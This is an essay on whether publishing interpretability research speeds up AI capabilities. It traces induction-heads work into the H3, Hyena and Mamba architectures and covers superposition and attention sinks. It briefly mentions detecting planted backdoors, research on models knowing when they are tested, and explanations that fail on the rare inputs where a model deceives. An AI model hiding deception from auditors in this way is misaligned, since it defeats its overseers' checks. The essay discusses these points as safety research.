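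Others tried to sort the dangerous topics from the safe ones, but their lists conflict. Kross considered a project dangerous if it shows more clearly how an AI thinks without providing a reliable way to change it, and less dangerous if it helps people steer the AI. Hobbhahn and Chan considered methods that only detect things, such as probes, comparatively safe. They worried more about basic insights that could change how people design or train networks. Better steering can itself be a capabilities gain. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argues that ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so fast if it hadn't been helpful.

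*The risk-reward tradeoff*, by Convergence Analysis, argues that narrow studies of one model, such as Nanda's work on modular addition, are unlikely to help capabilities. It also considers explanations made for humans much safer than explanations an AI could use, because an AI that understands itself could improve itself. That distinction has become hard to maintain now that researchers use AI agents to investigate other models. The paper's main example of a dangerous insight, DeepMind's Chinchilla study, is also a poor example of interpretability research. The study worked out how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, and this led directly to a better model. But it did so by training many models and comparing their performance, without explaining what happened inside them.

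Charbel-Raphaël doubted in 2023 that interpretability would do much for safety, and claimed that once it became useful, it would be too dangerous to publish. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the dual-use worry applies equally to any technique for building aligned models, so it is no reason to prefer other such techniques over interpretability.

Around the turn of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed the essay and graded its claims. He gave the claim about publishing the lowest grade, "basically wrong", with a less than 10% chance of being right. By then researchers were making progress with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. He now thought that even if these became useful for safety, they probably wouldn't boost capabilities much. He still preferred other kinds of safety work. He also wouldn't have been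 very surprised if interpretability led to a completely new way of building AI that needs far less data. This is the sort of rare, large effect that Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind, so his revised verdict is better evidence about sparse autoencoders than about future interpretability discoveries.

Among the people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, the one most in favour of openness is named only as Richard, presumably Richard Ngo. He considered so many other problems more worrying than publishing interpretability work that he suspected critics of publication of following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities instead of weighing the consequences. He distrusted new rules for such complicated decisions. Soares also thought other problems were more urgent in 2023, so the two disagreed mainly about whether publication would become a bigger problem.

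Ngo also replied to Charbel-Raphaël that big breakthroughs open up possibilities nobody could have imagined beforehand. Galileo, for example, could not have justified astronomy by its practical uses, he argued. He strongly opposed giving up useful work for fear that it might encourage other people to do harm. This is a good argument for doing the research but a weaker one for publishing everything, because if nobody can foresee what a breakthrough will lead to, it could also advance AI capabilities.

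The worry persists. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* complained in 2024 that the field generally lacked any closure to keep its work from advancing capabilities, and advised researchers to ask who would cite their work. In a later review, its author mostly stood by the claim that interpretability has strong potential to boost capabilities. But researchers now more often have to respond to the criticism that their work is useless. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, observed that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. One participant in the 2025 LessWrong discussion was not very worried about capability gains from mechanistic interpretability because they didn't expect it to work very well.

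## Whether understanding a network also shows how to improve it

Keeping interpretability research private makes sense only if its findings help people build stronger systems. Soares found this plausible but didn't explain how it would happen. Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways interpretability findings could improve capabilities.

### Three routes

An interpretability finding can itself be an improvement. Suppose a team redesigns the MLPs in a transformer so that each neuron responds to a single concept, purely to make the network easier to read. Nearly all the neurons turn out to be inactive for any given token, so skipping them halves the compute needed to run the model. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case. The closest was SoLU, a change to how neurons respond to their inputs, which made networks somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance.

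A finding can also give someone else an idea. Suppose a team reports that a model works out who "she" refers to again in every sentence, and uses several layers to do it. An engineer at another company reads this and adds a small memory for keeping track of the people in a text. The first team has built nothing and may never hear of the engineer. Real examples are H3 and Hyena, the two architectures whose papers credited work on induction heads.

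The third route is through tools that speed up ordinary development. Suppose a developer is teaching a model to convert units and normally trains it for a day before testing it. A tool that shows after an hour whether the model is learning the arithmetic or memorising the examples lets the developer abandon bad runs early and try more training recipes in the same week. One reply to *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argued that an interpretability tool that works as a debugger is useful for almost anything people do with models.

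Withholding research works best against the second route, where someone outside the project supplies the missing step. On the other two routes, whoever did the research already has the improvement or the tool. If that is a company that builds powerful models, secrecy keeps the gain from its competitors but doesn't stop the company from using it.

James Payor thought gains in understanding tend not to last because someone uses them to design a better architecture or make the model larger, which leaves researchers with a new and more complicated network. One of Payor's examples was storing weights with less precision so that models run faster, but Payor admitted that the examples weren't great.

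### Superposition as an example

Several people in the debate worried about what would happen if researchers solved superposition, the packing of many features into few neurons.

The smallest case is two features that share one number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present, and let the network store only

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

The network reads the first feature as $h$ when $h$ is positive and the second as $-h$ when $h$ is negative, and it reads each as zero otherwise. If $f_1=0.8$ and $f_2=0$, it recovers both values exactly. If $f_1=0.8$ and $f_2=0.5$, then $h=0.8-0.5=0.3$, and it gets both wrong. Such errors are called interference. But if each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, they occur together only once in 10,000 inputs, so the network has nearly doubled its storage with little loss of accuracy.

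Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured what interference costs when a network packs in far more features than it has dimensions, the separate numbers in a layer's list of activations. They trained toy networks to compress many features into $m$ dimensions and recover them. When a network represented all the features at once, most of its error came from overlaps between their directions $w_i$. The squared overlap of two such directions is typically about $1/m$, so the error shrinks in the same way:

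$$(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \approx \frac{1}{m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{error} \propto \frac{1}{m}$$

Four families of openly available language models fitted the rule that a network twice as wide makes half the error. This rule would partly explain why larger models perform better.

An engineer could use this result. Liu and his co-authors could raise or lower superposition with a single training setting, and among networks of equal width, those with more superposition made smaller errors. They expect their insights to inspire architectures that perform better with less computation and fewer parameters, which is the side effect Soares feared.

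Suppose someone worked out how trained networks limit interference, and how to do it better. Designers could then fit the same features into narrower layers. Most of the computation in a transformer layer grows with the square of its width, so a layer a third as wide would need about a ninth of the computation, close to the tenfold reduction that Hobbhahn and Chan imagined.

The theory suggests some room for such savings. Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that a single linear map that must read back any combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations need a width that grows only slightly faster than that number. But the search also takes computation, and a network has to compute with its features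 as well as store them. For some families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. The real saving could therefore be much smaller than ninefold.

Much also depends on the kind of solution. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a method for listing a network's features would be less useful to engineers than a basic insight into how transformers handle superposed features everywhere. Today's sparse autoencoders produce lists of uncertain quality. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

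Nanda considered superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and thought understanding it was well worth the side effects on AI capabilities. A commenter on the H3 case study mostly expected solving superposition to do more harm than good, but thought the balance would improve if advanced AI were close, because the benefits for alignment would come quickly.

### Are the two kinds of gain proportional?

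Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability research probably advances capabilities roughly in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. Lucius Bushnaq, who wanted researchers to be able to write a GPT-2-level model by hand, gave a reason to expect large gains in capabilities once they could. Engineers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, he argued, so there was little sign that these were close to the best that the hardware and data allow. Somebody who understood a language model well enough to write one would probably see how to write a better one.

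Another commenter imagined a tool that explained the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, so completely that a programmer could reproduce its play without the network. They expected such a tool to greatly advance AI capabilities as a side effect, and thought alignment needed tools of this standard. In their view, alignment and capabilities lie on the same path of technical development, and learning to aim a powerful system comes later than learning to build one. They therefore expected anyone who solves alignment to work out most of what goes into strong AI on the way, perhaps by accident.

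Proportionality and the technology tree have different consequences for publication. Suppose gains are strictly proportional, and publishing a finding that contains an amount $u$ of understanding brings extra safety value $au$ and outside harm $bu$. Then

$$S_2 - C_2 = (a-b)\,u$$

and the sign is the same for every finding. A field that believed this would publish everything or nothing, and a bigger finding would only raise the stakes. Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to sort findings by risk makes sense only if the ratio varies from one finding to the next, so they can't have meant the proportionality strictly.

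If there is a single technology tree, the order in which capability and safety gains arrive matters more than their ratio. Early findings help people build systems, and most of the safety value comes later. This supports Soares's forecast that the field will find serious capability gains before it makes AI safe.

The record so far can't settle either claim. One commenter on the H3 case study observed that interpretability had produced as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities. This fits proportionality, but it would also fit any ratio between the two, because both amounts are close to zero.

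### Writing networks by hand

In July 2026 Bushnaq and a colleague, who did most of the work, posed a small version of the hand-writing problem as a public challenge. A network takes two tokens as input and has to output a label. Each pair's label is random, so the network can only memorise it. The challenge is to write weights that store as many of these "facts" as possible, without any training.

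In the pair's solution, every label gets a set of neurons, and the input weights keep those neurons silent whenever the label is correct. Each active neuron lowers its label's score. The correct label therefore scores exactly zero, and any other label scores less if at least one of its neurons is active. At 90% accuracy, this method stored about a tenth as many facts as a trained network of the same size.

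The researchers gave the challenge to AI agents, which soon found methods that stored about as many facts as the trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. But these methods don't explain how a trained network stores its facts, and the agents next had to look for a method that produces weights like those from training. In this toy problem, it was possible to match a trained network's performance before understanding the network, which doesn't fit well with the idea that understanding and capabilities advance together.

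*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes replacing parts of real language models with readable programs. A language model wrote Python programs that predict from the text alone which tokens an attention head will attend to, and fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2 and two larger models. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs made the models worse, raising perplexity by 16% on average at best. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so this is like going from 20 options to about 23. The other heads and the MLPs were unchanged, and nobody is yet close to writing all of GPT-2 by hand.

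### Scale, trial and error

Hobbhahn and Chan accepted that most progress in AI has come from scale and tinkering, and thought that detailed studies of particular networks had made very little difference to capabilities. Chan cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs based on human knowledge. Chan thought it applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into networks. Only a few exceptions came up in the discussion, including attention and better ways of representing each token's position in a transformer.

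Potts uses the last of these exceptions to argue for the opposite view. Early transformers gave every position in a text its own marker, and making the models larger would not have been enough for them to handle very long texts. Researchers studied what the models had learned about position and found schemes that scaled better. Potts also gives examples from computer vision. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's decisions back to its input, and used it to find a classifier that beat the previous best. More recently, researchers improved vision transformers by adding "register tokens", blank slots where a network can store information that it would otherwise write over parts of the image.

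These cases show that understanding a network can help people improve it. They are weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability, because Potts also counts informal analysis guided by intuition. Much of the list would not meet the stricter definition, which requires causal tests on a network's internals.

Two people discussing Hobbhahn and Chan's post tried to turn the question into a bet. One thought that top machine-learning researchers would often recommend Chris Olah's articles if asked what to read to become a better engineer. The other expected them to recommend practical advice about debugging and software libraries, and put the odds at about four to one that none of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten most recommended. The first would take the bet only at two to one in their own favour.

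The history of improving networks by trial and error limits how much we can expect understanding them to help, but it doesn't show that understanding is no help. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability had contributed little because it lagged too far behind the best models to be useful, and that this could change once it caught up.

### Designs that cost performance

Stephen Casper pointed out that making a network more interpretable has usually made it worse at its task. His examples included splitting a network into separate modules and forcing its information through a narrow channel, though there were exceptions, such as tools for editing models. Casper thought it might be especially important to publish work that makes this tradeoff, because it has little to offer someone who only wants performance.

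This nearly contradicts the premise of the first route, because a redesign that lowers performance doesn't improve capabilities. It doesn't affect the other two routes, because an engineer can use an idea or a tool from interpretability research without adopting a less capable network.

One commenter on the H3 case study wanted to go further and develop models that are interpretable from the start and deliberately unlike the leading ones. Another liked the proposal but compared it to building a safe campfire next to someone building a huge bonfire, because a safer but slower approach makes little difference unless the other developers slow down too.

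### Measuring the side effects

A participant in another online debate objected that people were assuming safety and capabilities were entangled when they could measure whether this was true. Researchers can record a model's general capabilities, such as its accuracy across many tasks, alongside a safety score, such as how well they can detect planted backdoors. If a technique raises the detection rate from 60% to 85% and leaves general accuracy at 70%, it has no capabilities externality by this test. The participant said that research on network transparency had almost no capabilities externalities, and asked for one major advance that it had decisively influenced.

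If a technique passes the test, the premise is false for that technique, but only on the first route. An explanation of induction heads would pass easily, because explaining a model doesn't change its scores. Yet someone answered the participant's request by citing Hyena, which was inspired by that explanation. A benchmark can't measure the ideas that readers will get from a paper. Nanda suggested that researchers ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models, but they can only guess at the answer.

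The result also depends on what one counts as a capability. In a related exchange, one person argued that confident false statements were keeping companies from using AI in many products, so making models honest would be a huge commercial gain. Someone replied that training a model to be truthful also rewards it for knowing more, whereas an honest model only has to report what it believes. Training for honesty may therefore leave accuracy scores flat, but a company that can now sell its model will still invest more in AI.

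### Targeted research

Some researchers hope to separate the two kinds of gain by choosing narrower questions. The commenter who expected a solution to superposition to be harmful said that all the capabilities papers that used interpretability relied on Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which explored how transformers function in general. The commenter compared this with a smaller project that studied how models represent values and goals, and led to *activation additions*. To change a model's behaviour with this technique, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and later adds the difference to the model's activations.

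The commenter explained the difference by saying that improving capabilities is easier than improving alignment, so broad exploration mostly turns up easy gains in capabilities, while a study of values is more likely to turn up something about values. They advised researchers to study how models represent values and to report only results about that. The commenter therefore accepted the premise for general research but rejected it for well-chosen topics.

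Others in the discussion found the comparison unfair. Ambitious interpretability aims at a broad understanding of models, so one shouldn't judge it by the number of alignment techniques it has produced. It had also contributed to a technique that was much like activation additions but developed independently. One participant traced the inspiration for that technique to a study of a small network that plays the board game Othello. A narrow project can also miss problems that nobody yet knows to look for.

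One participant questioned whether new findings will mostly help capabilities just because improving capabilities is easier. A task may be easy because there are already many ways to do it, in which case one more adds little. If a company has 200 promising ideas for a better model and can test only 20, it may never test a new idea from an interpretability paper. By contrast, the first workable method for a hard alignment problem could matter a great deal. Understanding a network can still help engineers, but this argument suggests that the help may often be worth less to them than to alignment researchers.

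Research that sounds like safety work can still be risky. One commenter worried about studies of when models show situational awareness (knowledge of what they are and whether someone is testing them), because developers could use the findings to make models more aware. Another replied that such findings would probably come more easily from ordinary behavioural tests than from mechanistic interpretability.

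### Capability gains that are easier to oversee

One can also accept the premise but deny that the gains are bad. Someone replying to Soares expected advances based on interpretability to be interpretable themselves. Another reply compared two possible futures, both five years away. In one, interpretability tools have brought capabilities forward by six months, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily. In the other, capabilities arrive six months later and the tools don't exist. The writer preferred the first.

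Hobbhahn and Chan thought that if a breakthrough in superposition made transformers both cheaper and easier to read, the result might be better than a world where models improve only through scale and trial and error. But they expected other developers to quickly modify the readable design by trial and error, making it harder to interpret. Payor similarly thought that people who understand the components of an advanced AI may still not understand the AI that someone builds from them. The extra capability is likely to survive such changes because developers test for it, but the design will stay readable only if somebody insists on it.

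### The argument that the valuable part can't be explained

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) presents another argument against the premise, this one philosophical. Cheng argues that if people could explain a large language model completely, they would have a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no readable rules can capture everything a model does, and that what they leave out is precisely the valuable part.

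If this is right, engineers could learn only the parts of a language model that have little value. Nobody would ever understand a model well enough to write one by hand, and the leap in capabilities that Bushnaq expected from such understanding wouldn't happen.

The comparison with expert systems is the weak step. Their failure shows the limits of what specialists could put into words in an interview. Rules extracted from a trained network wouldn't have those limits, and there could be vastly more of them. An explanation also doesn't have to consist of if-then rules. Nanda's account of modular addition uses sines and cosines, which vary continuously, and people can read it. Potts, replying to sceptics in general, adds that neural networks should be easier to study than living things, because people designed them and can inspect them completely, and biologists haven't given up.

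Even if Cheng is right about complete explanations, partial ones could still matter. Cheng agrees, and thinks interpretability research should aim to reduce the most dangerous blind spots. But engineers can use partial explanations too, as H3 and Hyena showed. Cheng also cites a mathematical result that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. An engineer looking for a better design can tolerate those errors, since a trial run will show whether the idea works. But an auditor who needs to rule out rare deception can't rely on such an explanation, because the inputs where it fails may be the ones where the model deceives. This limit would therefore reduce interpretability's value for safety more than its usefulness for capabilities.

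## What research on induction heads contributed to new model architectures

H3 and Hyena are the best-documented cases of engineers using an interpretability finding to design a new kind of network. Anthropic published the finding, which concerned induction heads, as safety research in March 2022. A third architecture, Mamba, had also drawn on it by the end of 2023, and several companies have since built Mamba layers into their models.

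### How an induction head works

For every token, an attention head computes a query, a list of numbers that works like a search term, and a key, which works like a label. It compares the query $q_i$ of the current token with the key $k_j$ of each token up to that point, and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

The head then copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

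The induction circuit needs two heads in different layers because a key computed from one word alone contains no information about the word before it. To complete a second "Harry" with "Potter", the induction head has to find the word that came after the first "Harry". The earlier head adds information about "Harry" to the residual stream at "Potter". The induction head computes its keys from the updated stream, so its query at the second "Harry" matches the key at "Potter", which gets most of the attention weight.

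The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including a name that never occurred in training. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't carry them out because it has no earlier head to do the marking.

### What Anthropic's paper showed

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads and fuzzier versions of them might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

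In every model with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token. Induction heads formed in the same short period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models also became better at completing "Dursleys", which comes up repeatedly, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

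Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so the team also intervened. They altered the attention heads so that each token's key was a mixture of its own key and the previous token's, in a proportion $s$ between 0 and 1 that the model learned:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

With this "smeared key", a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the team removed induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. The team didn't run this test on its largest models, so the evidence there was correlational.

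Despite that gap, the theory gave engineers a plausible explanation of what attention is good at, and therefore what a competing architecture must be able to do.

### A toy task for new designs

That account led engineers to a small test called associative recall. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper that introduced H3, give this sequence as an example:

$$a\;\;2\;\;c\;\;4\;\;b\;\;3\;\;d\;\;1\;\;a\;\;\rightarrow\;\;?$$

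Each letter in the sequence is paired with a number, and the model has to give the number paired with the last letter. If $a$ was paired with 2 and the sequence ends in $a$, the answer is 2. The pairs differ from one sequence to the next, so memorising them in training doesn't help. An induction circuit solves the task easily. Its first head marks 2 as having followed $a$, and its second head finds that 2 when $a$ appears again.

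The task predates the research on induction heads, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it. They took from Olsson and colleagues the argument that success on such tasks explains most of what transformers learn from context. Because of that argument, a test that uses a small model and a vocabulary of ten symbols became a guide to designing large language models.

### Why engineers wanted to replace attention

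Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so a text of $N$ tokens needs $N(N+1)/2$ comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000, and a text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million, roughly a hundred times as many. When generating text, the model also has to store the keys and other data of all earlier tokens.

A state space model has a running memory, or state, of fixed size instead. It updates the state $x_i$ with each new input $u_i$ and computes its output $y_i$ from the result:

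$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i$$

Processing the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. During training, when the whole text is available at once, the fast Fourier transform can compute all the outputs in a number of steps that grows like $N\log N$, whereas attention's grows like $N^2$. For $N=8{,}192$, $N\log_2 N$ is about 106,000 and $N^2$ is about 67 million. The real difference in speed is much smaller, because graphics processors run attention very efficiently.

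The disadvantage is that everything the model might need later has to fit into the state. In 2022, state space models did well on audio but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

### H3

Fu and colleagues used the toy tasks to find out why. Two existing state space models got 86% and 78% on associative recall, where guessing gives 25%. On a related task, recalling the token that had followed a special marker, they got 36% and 7%. Attention got 100% on both. The team concluded that state space models were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens far apart in a text. They designed the H3 layer to do both:

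$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are lists of numbers computed from each token, as in attention, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The shift part is a short-term memory of the last few tokens, and the diagonal part is a long-term memory. In the example sequence, the short-term memory still holds $a$ when 2 arrives, so the inner multiplication lets 2 into the long-term memory. The 2 stays there through the other pairs until $a$ comes up again, when multiplying by $Q$ retrieves the 2. The short-term memory plays the same role as the first head in an induction circuit.

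H3 scored 99.8% on associative recall. An H3 language model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 21.0 on a collection of web pages, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the best of the older state space models. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer, at 19.6. With 1.3 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,536 tokens, the hybrid generated 2.4 times as many tokens per second as a transformer.

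Induction heads are relevant to H3's quality but not to its speed, which came from its fixed-size state. A new algorithm for graphics processors made the model practical to train.

### Hyena

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), who again included Fu and Dao, used a set of small tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", including recall and induction, to identify three properties that a replacement for attention should keep. The way it combines tokens should depend on the text, its number of parameters shouldn't grow with the length of the text, and any token should be able to draw on any earlier one. Hyena alternates multiplications like those in H3 with very long filters, which a small network generates.

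In a recall test with 131,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 30, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. A Hyena language model with about 350 million parameters almost matched a transformer (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) with nearly 20% less training computation. Hyena was no faster than highly optimised attention on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, but it was twice as fast at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

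*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes the Hyena team as saying their work "would not have been possible without" several things, including research on the mechanisms of transformers. The team's first example of that research was Olsson and colleagues' paper. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) mention two capabilities papers whose writers confirmed that the induction heads work was a core motivation.

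### Mamba

H3's state space layers and Hyena's filters apply the same fixed rule to every token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, identified this as the main weakness of such models and demonstrated it with two toy tasks. One was copying certain tokens while ignoring the filler between them. The other was the induction heads task, which they called "surprisingly predictive" of how well large models learn from context.

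Their remedy was to let the current token control how the memory changes. In the simplest case, the state $h_t$ follows

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where the model computes $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input $x_t$. At a filler word such as "um", $g_t$ can be close to 0, which leaves the memory as it was. At a name that matters later, $g_t$ can be close to 1, which writes the name into memory. Adding this *selection* to an older state space model raised its accuracy on the copying task from 18% to 97%.

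On the induction task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and answered perfectly on sequences of a million, while no other model tested worked beyond twice its training length. On standard language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, compared with 61.7% for a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the same data. Mamba also generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

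As a commenter on the paper pointed out, the million-token result is less impressive than it sounds. The toy task only requires the model to remember one relevant token. Unlike a transformer, Mamba can't perfectly reproduce a repeated passage if the passage is too long to fit into its state.

### A harder test of recall

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, tested these architectures on a harder version of associative recall, with 32 pairs in each sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192. They trained small models of several widths and measured the probability each assigned to the correct answer. Based and DeltaNet are two more recent alternatives to standard attention.

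| Architecture | Probability of the correct answer, best width |
|---|---|
| Attention | 100% |
| Based | 98.9% |
| Mamba | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% |
| Hyena | 29.9% |
| H3 | 1.8% |

H3 was built to solve associative recall, but it fails when a sequence has more than a few pairs to remember. Its near-perfect score came from a test with 20-token sequences and a vocabulary of ten. H3's perplexity was still close to a transformer's, presumably because most words in ordinary text are predictable without precise recall.

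The team then used interpretability methods to see how the successful models solved the task. They corrupted a letter in the sequence, such as the first $a$, so that the model could no longer answer. They then restored the original activations at a single position and checked whether the model could answer again. Transformers and Based could when the restored position was that of the number, so these models had stored the pair there, as an induction circuit does. Mamba usually stored it one position later, at the next letter.

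Mamba did this with its *short convolution*, a minor component that mixes each token with the three before it. Mamba failed to learn the task when the researchers narrowed the convolution to the current token alone, but succeeded when they let it include one previous token. Adding that token is nearly the same change as the smeared key that Olsson and colleagues tried in 2022. However, short convolutions can't be the whole explanation, since Hyena has them too.

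### Would these architectures have come anyway?

How much the induction heads paper contributed depends on what would have happened without it, and there are good reasons to think much the same would have happened, perhaps a little later.

Most of the ideas behind these architectures already existed. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to 2014 work on recurrent networks. State space models came from research on compressing the history of a signal, and the "hippo" in H3's full name refers to HiPPO, an earlier method of this kind. Gu and Dao prove that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of their selection mechanism, so someone could have developed the mechanism by generalizing those gates.

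Even the trick of mixing in the previous token had another source. In their blog post *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues explain that Hyena's short filters generalise a feature of RWKV, an attention-free model by a separate team that first appeared in 2021. They mention the smeared key only as a similar idea. They think any attention-free model for long texts is worse at learning from context without some such component.

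In a March 2024 note on Mamba, Chan tentatively argued that mechanistic interpretability didn't deserve a large share of the credit, because studying models on toy tasks wasn't new and Gu and Dao hadn't used the measures from the induction heads paper. Someone replied that state space models could have reached the same stage without any interpretability research, and that the phrase "inspired by" doesn't show how much the research contributed.

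The reply is right that an acknowledgement doesn't measure how much a paper contributed. Researchers can be generous in their thanks, and they can also forget where an idea came from. But that doesn't show the contribution was zero. Associative recall had for years been one test among many. Olsson and colleagues gave engineers a reason to think that this ability was what state space models lacked, and H3 appeared nine months later. The most plausible effect is that engineers focused on this ability sooner, though nobody knows whether that saved them two months or two years.

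The outside harm from publishing was therefore probably a modest speed-up. If the paper had stayed private, H3's designers would have had one less reason to build it, but they would still have had nearly all the parts.

### From toy tasks to products

Much of the reassurance in 2023 rested on Nanda and Chan's argument that such designs were extremely unlikely to improve the leading models. When H3 first came up, Chan knew of no advance crediting interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. In the note on Mamba, Chan wrote that the argument now felt "substantially weaker" and called this line of work the strongest case for concrete capabilities externalities from mechanistic interpretability. Chan did not know, however, whether Mamba was a big deal.

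Since then, companies have released models that mix the two kinds of layer, as H3's hybrid did. AI21 Labs' Jamba, released in March 2024, has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, from October 2025, mostly use nine layers of Mamba's successor for each attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family also combines the two. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three layers of a DeltaNet variant for each attention layer.

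The recall tests help explain this mixture. The layers that need less compute handle most of the processing, and a few attention layers look up exact details. A theoretical result also supports the design. Recurrent networks can't solve associative recall in general, even if they write out their reasoning, but adding a single transformer layer makes it possible.

Jamba's developers used interpretability to explain a result they had already obtained by trying different mixtures of attention and Mamba layers. A pure Mamba model often failed to follow the format of examples in its prompt, while the hybrid succeeded, and they suggested that induction heads in the hybrid's attention layers made the difference. IBM and Alibaba have promoted their hybrids mainly as a way to process long texts cheaply. Any influence that research on induction heads had on IBM's Granite came through Mamba.

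All of these models have published weights, so anyone can see what layers they contain. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their architectures secret. If one of them had learned something valuable from an interpretability paper, it would have little reason to tell its competitors. The lack of known cases among the leading models is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Citations also don't capture cases where an engineer gets an idea from a paper and never writes anything up.

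### Attention sinks

The person who doubted interpretability's influence on Mamba thought that simpler kinds of analysis had helped capabilities more directly, especially by making models faster to run. One of their examples was research on *attention sinks*.

In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that many attention heads put a large share of their weight on the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens are unimportant. They attributed this to the requirement that a head's weights add up to 1. When no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are always available.

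This explained why output collapsed when developers tried to save memory in long conversations by letting models discard the oldest tokens, which included the sinks. Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens along with the most recent ones, which let existing models process millions of tokens without further training, although the models still couldn't use what they had discarded.

The idea later reached a major developer's models. In gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, each attention head has an additional learned number $b$ in the denominator. If $s_j$ is the match between the current token and token $j$, the weight is

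$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

If four tokens all have a score of 0, an ordinary head must give each a weight of 0.25. A head with $b = 5$ gives the four a combined weight of less than 0.03, so it can effectively ignore the text. In its description of the models, OpenAI compares this to attention sinks and to an earlier proposal for changing the same formula. The connection between an analysis and a released model is easier to follow here than it is for induction heads.

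Potts counts both cases as successes of interpretability. He says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, naming H3 and Based, and that sustained study of attention, including sinks, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Based is the stronger example because it did far better than H3 in the 2025 recall study, which Potts also worked on.

Olsson and colleagues presented their work as a contribution to safety, and the new architectures were a side effect. Xiao and colleagues, however, were trying to make language models cheaper to run. Their result was therefore not a side effect of safety research, and safety researchers would not have prevented it by keeping their own findings private.

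## Interpretability used to train models

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no interpretability finding that had directly improved a model. Three years later, Goodfire was selling such improvements. The company, then less than two years old, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Around the same time, it published a plan to use interpretability during training. Goodfire's interpretability researchers change the models themselves, so capabilities can improve without anyone reading a paper, unlike with H3 and Hyena.

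### Intentional design

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the training data and try again. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, proposes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* to observe what a model is learning from each piece of data and to correct it during training. He calls this *intentional design*.

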